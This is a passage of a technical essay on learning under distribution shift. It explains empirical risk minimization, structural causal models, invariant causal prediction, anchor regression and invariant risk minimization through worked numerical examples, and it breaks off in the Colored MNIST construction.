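# Causal and Invariance-Based Learning as a Remedy for Failures under Distribution Shift

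## Distribution shift and the vocabulary of causal models

A machine-learning model often loses accuracy on data that differ from its training data, a difference called distribution shift. One proposed remedy is for the model to learn how the quantity it predicts is caused, or at least to find features whose relation to that quantity stays the same across settings. Researchers disagree about whether this works better than ordinary training, and their dispute is hard to follow without some vocabulary from statistics and causal modelling.

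The standard illustration is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), in which a neural network learns to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the network can reach a low training error by labeling pictures with green backgrounds as cows and those with beige backgrounds as camels. It then fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches. The link between background and animal is a spurious correlation, an association between a feature and the label that may weaken or reverse in other settings.

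Real systems fail in a very similar way. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave a commercial image tagger a photograph of a cow in an alpine pasture, and it returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". To test the problem more systematically, they trained a network on photographs from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes, at ten locations in the American Southwest. Its error rate was 19% on other photographs from those locations and 41% on photographs from nine locations absent from the training data. The overall mix of species was similar in both tests, so an unfamiliar mix probably does not explain the gap.

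Each camera location here is an environment (or domain), a source or setting of data with its own distribution. A hospital, a country or a year can also be an environment. The network's in-distribution accuracy was about 81%, and its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, measured in environments that contributed no training data, was about 59%.

### What ordinary training guarantees

Ordinary training means empirical risk minimization (ERM), one of two principles for learning a function from data that Vapnik (1991) considered in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*. The risk R(f) of a predictor f is its expected error on a new example. We can't compute it because we don't know the distribution that new examples come from. ERM instead picks the f that minimizes the average error on the training examples, R_emp(f). If the data come from several environments, ERM pools them.

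The substitution has a theorem behind it. In the form that Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, give, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every f in the class of functions under consideration:

R(f) ≤ R_emp(f) + √[ (h(log(2m/h) + 1) + log(4/δ)) / m ]

Here m is the number of training examples, and h is the flexibility of the class, measured as the largest number of points that its functions can sort into two groups in every possible way (three for straight lines in a plane). If m is large compared with h, the square root is small, and a low training error implies a low error on new examples.

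But the R(f) on the left is the risk under the same distribution that produced the training data. The proof treats the training errors as a random sample of future errors. When the data break this assumption, Schölkopf and von Kügelgen write, "all bets are off". A million more images of cows in pastures, for example, would shrink the square root without improving predictions for cows on the beach.

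Jalaldoust (2026) states in *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* that, without information relating the training distribution (the source) to the new one (the target), no rule based on the source can control the error on the target. Every method that offers robustness therefore assumes something about how environments differ, and most of the debate over these methods is about which assumption to make.

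### Kinds of shift

Let X be the features and Y the label. For a model that predicts bacterial pneumonia from chest X-rays, X is the image and Y is whether the patient has the disease. The joint distribution of X and Y factors as P(X)P(Y|X) or as P(Y)P(X|Y), and shifts are usually named according to which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. A hospital might train a pneumonia model on X-rays from young patients and then use it on older ones. The X-rays look different as a group, but any given X-ray still implies the same chance of pneumonia.

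In label shift, the class frequencies change but P(X|Y) stays the same. During an outbreak, for example, more patients have pneumonia, but the disease looks the same on X-rays. Suppose a certain shadow appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it. If 1% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has about a 7% chance of having it. If 10% have it, the chance is about 47%. A model trained before the outbreak will therefore badly underestimate the risk of pneumonia in such patients. Correcting this is fairly simple if someone knows the new frequency. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends reweighting the classes or recalibrating the model's assumptions about how common each one is.

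Concept shift is a change in the relation between features and label. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives a case that fits the same model. Before 2020 a radiologist might have labelled certain patchy, hazy areas on a chest X-ray as bacterial pneumonia, and after 2020 as COVID-19 pneumonia. The picture is the same and the right answer is different, so no reweighting of the old records will help. (Strict definitions also require that P(X) stay fixed. In the broad sense any change in P(Y|X) counts, and then label shift usually brings some concept shift with it, as the shadow example shows.)

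Pure cases are uncommon. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) argues that in medicine several components usually change at once. Its more basic objection is that the classification describes a shift without explaining it. In the paper's invented example, a model that predicts sepsis works at one hospital and fails at another. The inputs are distributed differently, so the engineers reweight the training data as they would for covariate shift, but performance hardly improves. The two hospitals turn out to use different monitoring equipment, and the remedy is to calibrate the measurements. Telling such situations apart requires a description of how the data arise.

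### A causal model with three variables

A structural causal model supplies that description. It is a set of equations, one per variable, each of which computes its variable from its direct causes and some random noise. Butler and colleagues use an example in which smoking raises the risk of lung cancer and lung cancer leads to weight loss:

smoking → lung cancer → weight loss

With C for the cause, Y for the label and S for the effect (a symptom), the equations are:

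C := f_C(N_C)
Y := f_Y(C, N_Y)
S := f_S(Y, N_S)

The N terms are the noise, which covers everything the model leaves out. The sign ":=" marks a one-way assignment, so an equation in which cancer produces weight loss can't be reversed to mean that weight loss produces cancer.

An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. If a government ends smoking, for example, the first equation becomes C := 0. Fewer people get cancer and fewer lose weight, so the distributions of all three variables change, but the functions f_Y and f_S do not. If a feeding programme instead keeps every patient's weight constant, the third equation becomes S := 0. Smoking and cancer are unaffected, but weight loss no longer carries any information about cancer. Intervening on a variable therefore differs from observing it. A doctor who sees unexplained weight loss should worry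 more about cancer, but dieting does not make a patient more likely to have it.

Both of these interventions are "hard", meaning they fix a variable at a constant. A "soft" intervention replaces the variable's function or its noise. Butler and colleagues give the example of a health service that offers lung screening to more people. Doctors then catch some cancers earlier, and the average patient has lost less weight at diagnosis. Weight loss still depends on cancer, but less strongly, so a model trained on the old relationship will make errors on the new patients.

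The causal parents of a variable are its direct causes, so the only parent of lung cancer in this graph is smoking. Weight loss is an anti-causal feature, meaning an effect of the variable being predicted. The distinction goes back to *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012). It can be hard to apply in practice because it depends on where the labels came from. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image first. If a dermatologist labels photographs of moles by eye, editing the photograph would change the label, so the image causes the label. If the label comes from a biopsy, editing the photograph would not change it. In that case the disease causes the mole's appearance, and the photograph is an anti-causal feature.

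"Anti-causal" does not mean "spurious", since anti-causal features can be useful predictors, as when doctors diagnose from symptoms. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog, 2018) shows, for this same three-variable chain, that P(Y|C,S), the prediction from cause and symptom together, does not change if only the distribution of the cause differs between environments. It can change if something alters f_S. Predicting from the label's parents alone avoids this problem, because the label's distribution given its parents is the same in every environment, provided nobody intervenes on the label itself (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026, *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*).

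A hidden confounder complicates this. Age, occupational hazards and poverty affect both who smokes and who gets lung cancer. If the records omit occupation, and many smokers in the training region also breathe harmful dust at work, some of the apparent effect of smoking is due to the dust. If the model is then used in a region with cleaner workplaces, P(Y|C) changes because the distribution of the unrecorded variable differs, even though every mechanism is the same. Butler and colleagues consider such confounder shifts particularly important in healthcare. In the equations, a hidden confounder makes N_C and N_Y dependent, and causal analyses commonly assume that there is no such dependence.

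### Average risk and worst-case risk

Suppose there are many possible environments, and let R_e(f) be the risk of predictor f in environment e. There are at least two ways to boil these numbers down to one. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, set them side by side:

average risk = the mean of R_e(f), with each environment weighted by its probability
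worst-case risk = the maximum of R_e(f) over a stated set of environments

The choice can reverse the ranking of two predictors. Arjovsky and colleagues give a numerical version of the three-variable chain that shows this. C is noise with variance σ², Y is C plus fresh noise with variance σ², and S is Y plus noise with variance 1. When σ² is 10, the best linear predictor from both features puts a weight of 1/11 on the cause, C, and 10/11 on the symptom, S, and its mean squared error is about 0.9. The best predictor from the cause alone has an error of 10.

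If some hospitals fail to record the symptom and enter zero, the two-feature predictor has an error of about 18 at those hospitals, while the cause-only predictor still has an error of 10. The cause-only predictor therefore has the lower worst-case risk, but it has the lower average risk only if more than about 52% of hospitals have this fault.

The size of the corruption also matters. Arjovsky and colleagues consider an environment that sets S to a million, which raises the two-feature predictor's error above 800 billion. Even if only one environment in ten billion were like this, the two-feature predictor would do worse on average than the predictor that uses only the cause. Their official set of environments is broader still, including hypothetical ones in which someone switches off the Sun. Over that set, only the predictor that uses just the cause has finite worst-case risk.

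Neither average error nor worst-case error is the correct measure. Eastwood and colleagues object that a predictor with a good average can do badly on large groups of environments, while one built for the worst case tends to be too cautious, since the worst case may hardly ever occur. As a compromise, they propose minimizing the error that a predictor stays below in, say, 90% of environments. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) argues that invariant predictors in particular are too cautious, because they discard a varying feature such as background colour even where it would have helped. Much of the disagreement over causal methods arises because some researchers prove theorems about the worst case while others report average accuracy.

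### What is known about the target

Researchers may also make different assumptions about how much the learner knows about the new environment. In domain generalization, the learner trains on labelled data from several environments and is tested on another, from which it has seen no data. In domain adaptation, it also has some data from the target environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, use "domain adaptation" only when the target data are unlabelled. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study a version with a few labelled target examples.

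A few labels from the target domain change the problem a lot. A hospital with fifty diagnosed patients of its own can start to check whether weight loss is still associated with cancer there, and it has little reason to guard against every possible hospital. But target data can't always be obtained or used. Butler and colleagues mention privacy law and the time and computing power that retraining takes as obstacles. The main dispute is therefore about domain generalization, where the learner has to decide what to rely on before seeing any target data.

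Researchers propose three ways to handle distribution shift. Arjovsky and colleagues, along with much of the causal literature, argue that a model should rely on causal mechanisms, or on features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment, because those relations should also hold in new ones. Defenders of ordinary training reply that ERM on all the features is at least as accurate on the shifts researchers have tested, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found when they tuned it carefully and compared it with eight other algorithms. Others expect large models with broad enough training to cope with shifts without causal methods, and they emphasize the role of data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes the robustness of CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions, mainly to its training distribution.

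## The case for predicting from causes

The argument for predicting from causes starts with the claim that a causal mechanism does not depend on what goes into it. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, expect this because they see the mechanism as a property of the physical world. If fewer people smoke, for example, smoke still damages a lung in the same way. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, traces the idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who realized by 1943 that the relation between an outcome and its causes should survive changes elsewhere in the system. Haavelmo called this autonomy. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who did much to develop structural causal models, calls it modularity because replacing one equation in the model leaves the others intact.

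The label's equation is Y := f_Y(parents, N_Y), so once we fix the values of the parents, the distribution of Y depends only on the function f_Y and the noise N_Y. An intervention on any variable other than Y changes neither, so P(Y | parents) is the same before and after it.

The invariance result requires the full set of direct causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, warn that an indirect cause, or an incomplete set of direct ones, may not give an invariant prediction. Suppose smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs. If manufacturers add better filters, the relation between smoking and cancer changes, but the relation between tar and cancer stays the same.

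### What stability costs

To see what it costs to ignore symptoms, take again the three-variable example from Arjovsky and colleagues, now with X1 for the cause, X2 for the symptom and s for σ²:

X1 := noise with variance s
Y := X1 + noise with variance s
X2 := Y + noise with variance 1

Someone who sees both features has two estimates of Y. X1 misses it by an error with variance s, and X2 misses it by an error with variance 1. The best linear predictor weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its error variance:

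weight on X1 = 1/(s + 1)
weight on X2 = s/(s + 1)
squared error = s/(s + 1)

These weights change with s. Arjovsky and colleagues use two training environments, one with s = 10 and one with s = 20, and the weight on X1 falls from 0.09 in the first to 0.05 in the second. Regression on X1 alone gives a weight of 1 for any s, but at s = 10 its squared error is 10, eleven times the 0.91 of the regression whose weights change.

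How much would the symptom have to deteriorate to make this a good trade? Keep s at 10, train the two-feature predictor as above, and let v be the noise variance of X2 in a new environment. The predictor's error there is (10 + 100v)/121, which reaches 10 when v = 12. So the noise variance in the symptom must rise from 1 to 12 before the causal predictor does better. (For other values of s the threshold is s + 2.)

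The twelvefold increase in noise variance raises the total variance of X2 only from 21 to 32, which an engineer glancing at the inputs might not find alarming. A constant error of about 3.3 in every reading of X2, less than one standard deviation, would raise the prediction error by the same amount. X2 is still useful at the threshold, since someone who knew about the extra noise could reweight the two features and bring the error down to 5.5. The original predictor does badly because its weights are out of date, and a few labelled examples from the new environment might be enough to fix them.

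### The worst-case theorem

If there is no limit to how far the symptom can deteriorate, the causal predictor has a much stronger claim. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove the general result. Take a set of features S whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment, and let 𝒫 be the collection of all environments in which that relation still holds, whatever happens to the other features. Then the regression on S alone minimizes

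the maximum, over all P in 𝒫, of E_P[(Y − prediction)²]

The reason is that 𝒫 is very large. For every environment in it, there is another with the same distribution of S and Y in which the remaining features are pure noise. If a predictor relies on those features, doing so can only increase its error there. In the worked example, replacing X2 with random numbers of variance 21 leaves X2's own distribution unchanged but raises the two-feature predictor's error to about 36, while the causal predictor's error stays at 10.

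When S is the set of parents and every intervention on the features is possible, the causal function is the only optimum. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) gives a short proof. Suppose a predictor f differs from the causal function at some point a. Under an intervention that sets the features to a, the causal function's error equals the variance of the label's noise, and f's error is larger by the square of the difference between the two functions at a. For example, if an intervention sets X1 to 0 and X2 to 5, the causal predictor's error is 10, as always, while the two-feature predictor's is about 31.

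The theorem depends on strong assumptions. One is that the data include all the parents, or at least that the label's noise is independent of the parents included. Suppose that half the variance of X1 comes from a hidden variable that also adds directly to Y, as workplace dust might for smokers. Regression on X1 then gives a weight of 1.5, although raising X1 by one unit raises Y by only one. More data won't correct this. Janzing (2019) shows in *Causal Regularization* that penalties on large weights, normally used to prevent overfitting, can also reduce this kind of error. But his proof relies on a highly idealized model of confounding, and he asks readers not to quote the result without saying so.

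The mechanism that produces the label must also stay the same in the new environment. Researchers can check this across the training environments but not beyond them, as Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge. In the worked example, if the noise in Y's equation doubles to 20, the causal predictor's error also doubles, while the two-feature predictor's error rises only from 0.91 to 0.99, because the symptom tracks the label however the label was produced.

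Finally, the theorem covers interventions of any size, and a predictor that guards against all of them gives up a lot of accuracy if most are small. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), who include three of the main advocates of causal prediction, concede in *Anchor regression* that real perturbations are seldom arbitrarily large and that exact invariance is too conservative in practice.

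Predicting from causes can also give a lower average error across environments. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues study a symptom of the form X2 = γY + noise, where γ is drawn at random for each environment. If γ is zero on average, a pooled regression on both features never has a lower expected error in new environments than a regression on the causes. Most symptoms that doctors use point in a consistent direction, though, and then the regression on the causes has the lower expected error only if γ varies enough. For the predictor trained above, where γ was 1, the standard deviation of γ would have to exceed about 0.74. If γ is normally distributed around 1, a standard deviation of 0.74 means the symptom points the wrong way in about one environment in eleven.

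This advantage also shrinks as the number of training environments grows. With very many, pooled regression approaches the linear predictor with the lowest average error, which can't be worse on average than the causal one. In *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019) prove that the pooled regression's weights on unstable features go to zero as the shifts between training environments grow. Their toy model resembles the worked example with every noise variance equal to 1. The pooled weight on the symptom is 1/(2 + V), where V is the variance of the shifts across environments, so it falls from 0.5 with no shifts to 0.01 when V is 98. Causal methods therefore help most when future shifts are larger than any in the training data.

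### Invariant causal prediction

So far we have assumed that someone knows which features are the causes. Haavelmo's insight was that causes give invariant predictions. Peters and colleagues reverse it and use invariance to search for causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, requires data from at least two environments and a significance level α, such as 5%. It works as follows:

1. For every subset of the features, including the empty set, regress the label on that subset.
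2. Test whether the regression has the same coefficients and equally distributed residuals (the gaps between label and prediction) in every environment. Reject the subset if the test fails at level α.
3. Return the features that appear in every accepted subset.

The two environments that Arjovsky and colleagues use are unsuitable here, as they point out themselves, because the noise in Y differs between them. So fix that noise at variance 10. In environment A, let X1 have variance 10 and the noise in X2 have variance 1. In environment B, let these be 20 and 12. Separate regressions in each environment then give the following:

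| Features used | Residual variance in A | Residual variance in B | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 30 | No |
| X1 | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| X2 | 0.95 | 8.6 | No |
| X1 and X2 | 0.91 | 5.5 | No |

With enough data, the test accepts only the subset that contains X1 alone, so the method correctly returns X1. It does this even though that subset predicts much worse in environment A than the other two non-empty subsets do.

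The true set of parents passes the test with probability at least 1 − α. When it passes, the intersection of the accepted sets can contain only true parents. So with α = 0.05, there is at least a 95% probability that every feature the method returns is a direct cause, no matter how many subsets it tests.

The drawback is that the method often returns few features or none. Suppose X1 had the same variance in A and B. The variance of Y would then be 20 in both, and the test would accept the empty set, so the intersection would be empty. This always happens with a single environment. Peters and colleagues prove that the method can find all the parents if, for example, the data include a separate intervention on every feature, and that in some graphs one well-placed intervention is enough. The available environments may not meet these conditions.

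If the environments do affect the label directly, Bühlmann argues that the method fails safely, since with enough data it rejects every subset and returns nothing. Small samples offer less protection. In the original environments, with s = 10 and s = 20 and a hundred records from each, the residual variance for X1 alone doubles from 10 to 20, so the test will almost certainly reject the true cause. For X2 alone it rises only from 0.95 to 0.98, so the test will probably miss the difference and accept X2. It will probably also accept both features together. The intersection then contains only X2, so the method reports the symptom as the cause.

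The search also takes a lot of computation. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, and thirty have over a billion. Peters and colleagues suggest limiting the number of causes in advance, or first discarding features that receive no weight in an ordinary regression.

Bühlmann describes a test on yeast that shows the method's strength and weakness. The data recorded the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 samples in which biologists had deleted a single gene. The researchers treated these as two environments and each gene in turn as the label, and held back some of the deletions to check the results. The method returned eight causal links, six of which proved to be strong effects. Most competing methods did no better than chance at picking out such effects. But eight links is very few, given that there were about 38 million ordered pairs of genes to choose from.

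Invariant causal prediction is so cautious that it predicts poorly. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues point out that if all the environments are identical, it returns the empty set and so always predicts the average, even though every feature would be safe to use. Their own method runs a similar test but picks the accepted subset of features with the lowest validation error, so it may include a symptom that happened to be stable during training. This makes the predictions more accurate but reintroduces some of the risk that the causal approach was meant to remove.

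### Protection against limited shifts

Rothenhäusler and colleagues look for a compromise between ordinary least squares and the causal predictor. Their method, anchor regression, uses a variable A, the anchor, that records where the variation between environments comes from, such as the hospital or the laboratory batch. It splits the residual into a part that A predicts and a remainder, and minimizes

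E[(remainder)²] + γ · E[(part that A predicts)²]

Here γ is a number the user chooses, unrelated to the γ in the symptom's equation above. At γ = 1 the two parts add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is least squares. As γ grows, the method increasingly penalizes errors that differ systematically between environments. In the limit it becomes instrumental-variable regression, a method from economics that recovers causal effects if A influences the label only through the features.

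The penalty has an exact meaning. In a linear model, the expression above equals the worst-case squared error over all shifts up to √γ times as large as those in training. To see this in the worked example, keep s at 10 and suppose that readings of X2 run one unit too high in half of the training data and one unit too low in the other half. Anchor regression gives X2 a weight of 10/(11 + γ) and X1 the rest. The squared errors in a new environment are:

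| Shift in X2 | Least squares (γ = 1) | Anchor regression (γ = 9) | Cause only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 2.75 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 10 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 10 | 70 | 28 | 10 |

For a shift of 3, the size that γ = 9 guards against, anchor regression beats both alternatives. It stays ahead of the cause-only predictor until the shift reaches about 5.4, so a user who expects moderate shifts would do better to keep the symptom as a predictor.

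The guarantee holds even if hidden confounders exist or the anchor affects the label directly, although the coefficients then no longer have a causal interpretation. But it covers only shifts in directions that the anchor produced during training. If all the training hospitals calibrated their equipment the same way, a large γ gives no protection at a hospital that calibrates differently. The user also has to guess the size of future shifts. Bühlmann suggests leaving out some environments and choosing the γ with the best worst-case performance on them, which works if they resemble future environments.

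Pfister and colleagues still require exact invariance but no longer restrict the predictors to causes of the label. They start from the label's Markov blanket, the smallest set of features that makes all the others irrelevant for predicting it. In a causal graph without hidden variables, this set consists of the label's parents, its direct effects, and the other parents of those effects. The "stable blanket" leaves out any direct effect whose own mechanism changes between environments, along with everything downstream of it. It keeps the parents, the stable effects, and the other parents of those stable effects. It is the whole Markov blanket when nothing changes between environments, and it shrinks to the parents when interventions target every feature.

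The gain can be large. If the worked example had a second symptom, X3 := Y + noise with variance 1, whose mechanism never changed, a predictor using X1 and X3 would have an error of 0.91 however X2's mechanism changed. It would be as accurate as the original two-feature predictor and as stable as the causal one. Kostin and colleagues give a medical example with two groups of patients who differ in skin tone. A model that predicts skin cancer should ignore a symptom that depends on skin tone, but it can use one that looks the same in both groups.

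Pfister and colleagues prove that the stable blanket has the lowest average squared error of all feature sets whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. This result does not establish which predictor has the lowest worst-case error. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) constructs a case in which a stable feature depends on both the label and another feature whose mechanism changes. A predictor that uses the stable feature can then have a higher worst-case error than one that omits it. The paper proposes estimating the worst-case error of each subset of stable features and choosing the subset with the lowest.

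This approach requires knowing or finding out which symptoms are stable. Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why ordinary training often beats invariant predictors on realistic benchmarks, including tabular ones. One is the failure to identify the right features, and the other is that the invariant features may predict poorly. Their theory for linear models suggests that causal knowledge is most useful when shifts are large, which fits the arithmetic above.

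### Transport with a known graph

With a causal graph and some data from the new environment, researchers can do more than pick out invariant features. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) study when a causal effect measured by experiment in one population can be carried over to another that researchers can only observe. They call this transportability. Their main tool is the selection diagram, a causal graph with extra nodes pointing to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. Leaving out the extra node for a variable means assuming that its mechanism is the same in both.

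In their simplest example, researchers run a randomized trial in Los Angeles and want to know how the treatment would work in New York, where people are older. If the effect within each age group is the same in both cities, they can reweight the Los Angeles results by New York's age distribution:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

Here z is age, do(x) means that everyone receives treatment x, and the asterisk marks New York. Suppose the treatment cures 60% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. If three quarters of patients in Los Angeles are young, the overall cure rate there is 50%. If only half of patients in New York are young, the expected rate there is 40%.

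Suppose the researchers recorded language proficiency instead of age, and that proficiency tends to vary with age but has no effect on the outcome. If proficiency is distributed differently in the two cities because New Yorkers are older, the Los Angeles cure rate needs adjusting. If the two populations are the same age but New Yorkers learn the language earlier, the Los Angeles rate applies as it stands. Both explanations can produce the same recorded data, so the researchers can't choose the right formula without knowing why the cities differ. This is why Pearl and Bareinboim call transportability a causal notion and not a statistical one.

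Given a selection diagram, algebraic rules determine whether the effect is transportable and, if so, which parts of the calculation to take from each population. The same reasoning applies to prediction, and Kostin and colleagues describe invariant prediction as a special case of it. If the diagram for the worked example has a selection node only at X1, the two-feature predictor carries over unchanged, and dropping the symptom would discard useful information. If there is a node at X2, the symptom's relation to the label must be re-estimated from new data or left out. Predicting from the parents alone is the fallback when every feature might have changed and there are no data to show how.

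### Are causal regularities local?

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objects that causal regularities are often local. On her view, a cause produces its usual effect because of a particular arrangement of background conditions, which we have no general reason to expect elsewhere. A fertilizer might raise yields on every farm in a rainy region and do nothing in a dry one. If she is right, then even when X does cause Y, we can't conclude from that alone that the relation between them will hold in the next environment.

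The objection concerns the assumption that the causal predictor depends on most, which is that the label's mechanism stays the same across environments. Suppose that in a new environment X1 stops affecting Y, so that Y is just noise with variance 10. The causal predictor still uses only X1, and its error is 20, twice that of always predicting zero. The two-feature predictor's error is 0.99, so the supposedly robust predictor does far worse when the label's mechanism changes in this way.

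Pearl and Bareinboim's framework requires researchers to state, case by case, which mechanisms they believe two populations share, rather than assume that all mechanisms are universal. The selection diagram makes each of those beliefs explicit so that others can dispute it. If there is no reason to believe that the populations share any mechanism, the diagram has a selection node at every variable and nothing transfers. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that this takes more knowledge than drawing a causal graph for one population, but they argue that any attempt to justify carrying findings from one population to another needs such knowledge.

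We can also treat the background condition as another cause. If rain determines whether the fertilizer works, then rain is a parent of yield, and the distribution of yield given both fertilizer and rain may well be the same everywhere. I think this is right, but it only turns the objection into a problem of missing data.

If every farm in the training data had plenty of rain, the data would contain no evidence that rain matters, and a model that ignored rain could pass a test for invariance across the farms. An agronomist would know to ask about rain and could add it to the causal diagram. But Arjovsky and colleagues point out that assuming a meaningful causal graph is awkward when the observed variables are the pixels of a photograph.

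## The case for learning invariant features

Invariant causal prediction and related methods choose among variables that someone has already defined, such as smoking or weight loss, but a photograph does not come with such variables. Arjovsky and colleagues treat the things photographed, such as an animal or a field, as the causes and effects. The same pixel may show a horn in one picture and grass in the next, so no fixed subset of pixels contains the cow and leaves out the pasture in every picture.

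In the worked example, suppose a sensor records only the sum of cause and symptom, A = X1 + X2, and their difference, B = X1 − X2. In the environments with s = 10 and s = 20, regression on A alone gives weights of 0.588 and 0.594, and regression on B alone gives −0.91 and −0.95. With both features, the weight on B moves from −0.41 to −0.45. Every non-empty subset therefore has a weight that changes, so a subset search with enough data rejects them all. Yet (A + B)/2 equals X1, which has a weight of 1 in both environments. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that if every recorded variable mixes causes with effects, no choice of variables can separate them.

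Finding a useful invariant subset of variables is hard even when the variables are meaningful. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* proves that merely deciding whether such a subset exists is NP-hard, even for linear models and two environments. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can do this quickly in every case.

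Arjovsky and colleagues propose to construct invariant features instead of selecting them. They call their method invariant risk minimization (IRM).

### One classifier for every environment

IRM splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. It solves this problem:

minimize over Φ and w: Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ)
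subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower risk than w

The first line is ordinary training error, summed over environments. The second line means that refitting the classifier on any single environment, with Φ fixed, could not improve on w there. Suppose Φ measures how green the picture is, and cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. A green picture then has a different probability of showing a cow in each country, so no single classifier is best in both. If Φ measures the animal's shape instead, the same classifier can be best in both countries.

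For the usual loss functions, IRM's constraint requires the average label, given the features, to be the same in every environment. Invariant causal prediction also requires the residuals to have the same distribution, so it rejected the true cause, X1, when the noise in Y differed between environments. IRM accepts X1 in that case.

The problem has two levels, because checking the constraint for any candidate Φ means solving another minimization in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace it with a version called IRMv1, which a neural network can be trained on directly:

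minimize over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ outputs the prediction itself, and w is a "dummy" classifier, a single number fixed at 1. If w were free, training could make the penalty tiny without changing any prediction, by shrinking Φ and enlarging w. Fixing w does not limit the predictions a linear model can make, because Φ can absorb any change in w.

A nonzero slope means that multiplying all the predictions by slightly more or less than 1 would reduce the error in environment e. In the worked example with s = 10 and s = 20, ERM puts a weight of 0.06 on X1 and 0.94 on X2. The slope is then +0.59 in the first environment, where the predictions are slightly too large, and −0.59 in the second, where they are slightly too small. The two slopes cancel in the pooled data, so ERM keeps these weights. The penalty is the sum of the squared slopes, which is 0.69.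 For the predictor that uses X1 alone, both slopes are zero. The only other linear predictor with no penalty always predicts zero. Its total error is 60, against 30 for X1, so the error term rules it out.

The penalty weight λ sets how much accuracy to give up for invariance. At λ = 0, IRMv1 is the same as ERM. In the worked example, the weight on the symptom falls from 0.94 at λ = 0 to about 0.46 at λ = 100 and 0.12 at λ = 10,000. It reaches zero only in the limit as λ goes to infinity.

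Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses of IRMv1. The objective can have several local minima, so the result may depend on the network's starting weights. The penalty also detects only errors that rescaling would fix, so it does not detect when a predictor has the right scale in every environment but its relation to the label could still vary in some more complicated way.

### The linear guarantee

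Invariance across the training environments is useful only if it extends to new ones. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it does in a linear setting, where the label is a linear function of hidden features Z1 plus noise independent of Z1. Other hidden features, Z2, such as symptoms, may be correlated with Z1 and the noise in any way. The learner's inputs are d linear mixtures of Z1 and Z2, and some linear formula recovers Z1 from them.

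Now take a linear representation of rank r, meaning that it keeps r independent directions of the input. If it satisfies the IRM constraint in all the training environments, it also satisfies it in every other environment of this form, provided that the number of training environments is greater than

d − r + d/r

and that they are diverse enough. The diversity condition is called linear general position. It means, roughly, that each new environment rules out some further wrong solutions. Two random halves of one dataset would not qualify, but Arjovsky and colleagues show that the condition fails only in exceptional cases. Their theorem does not require normally distributed data, a causal graph or any particular type of intervention.

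With 100 inputs, the theorem requires more than 199 environments for a representation of rank 1, more than 100 for rank 10, and more than 52 for rank 50. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, it requires more than 1,567 at rank 1, and few datasets come from that many hospitals or countries. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. The worked example supports their view, since the formula requires more than three environments but two were enough to single out X1 as the only useful predictor that incurs no penalty.

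"Invariant Risk Minimization" also tested the linear case in simulations with ten causes, ten effects and three training environments. Some of the simulations added hidden confounders or scrambled the inputs. IRM estimated the causal weights more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction in every condition, and its error was usually orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's.

Recognizing a cow requires a nonlinear representation, however, and Arjovsky and colleagues admit they could not find a nonlinear counterpart to their theorem. Others later proved that IRM can fail in nonlinear problems. Lu and colleagues give a nonlinear guarantee, but they have to assume that the hidden features follow a particular family of distributions and that there are no unobserved confounders.

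### Colored MNIST

The best-known evidence for IRM on images is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9. They prepared each image as follows:

1. Give it the label 0 if the digit is 0–4 and 1 if it is 5–9.
2. Flip the label with a probability of 25%.
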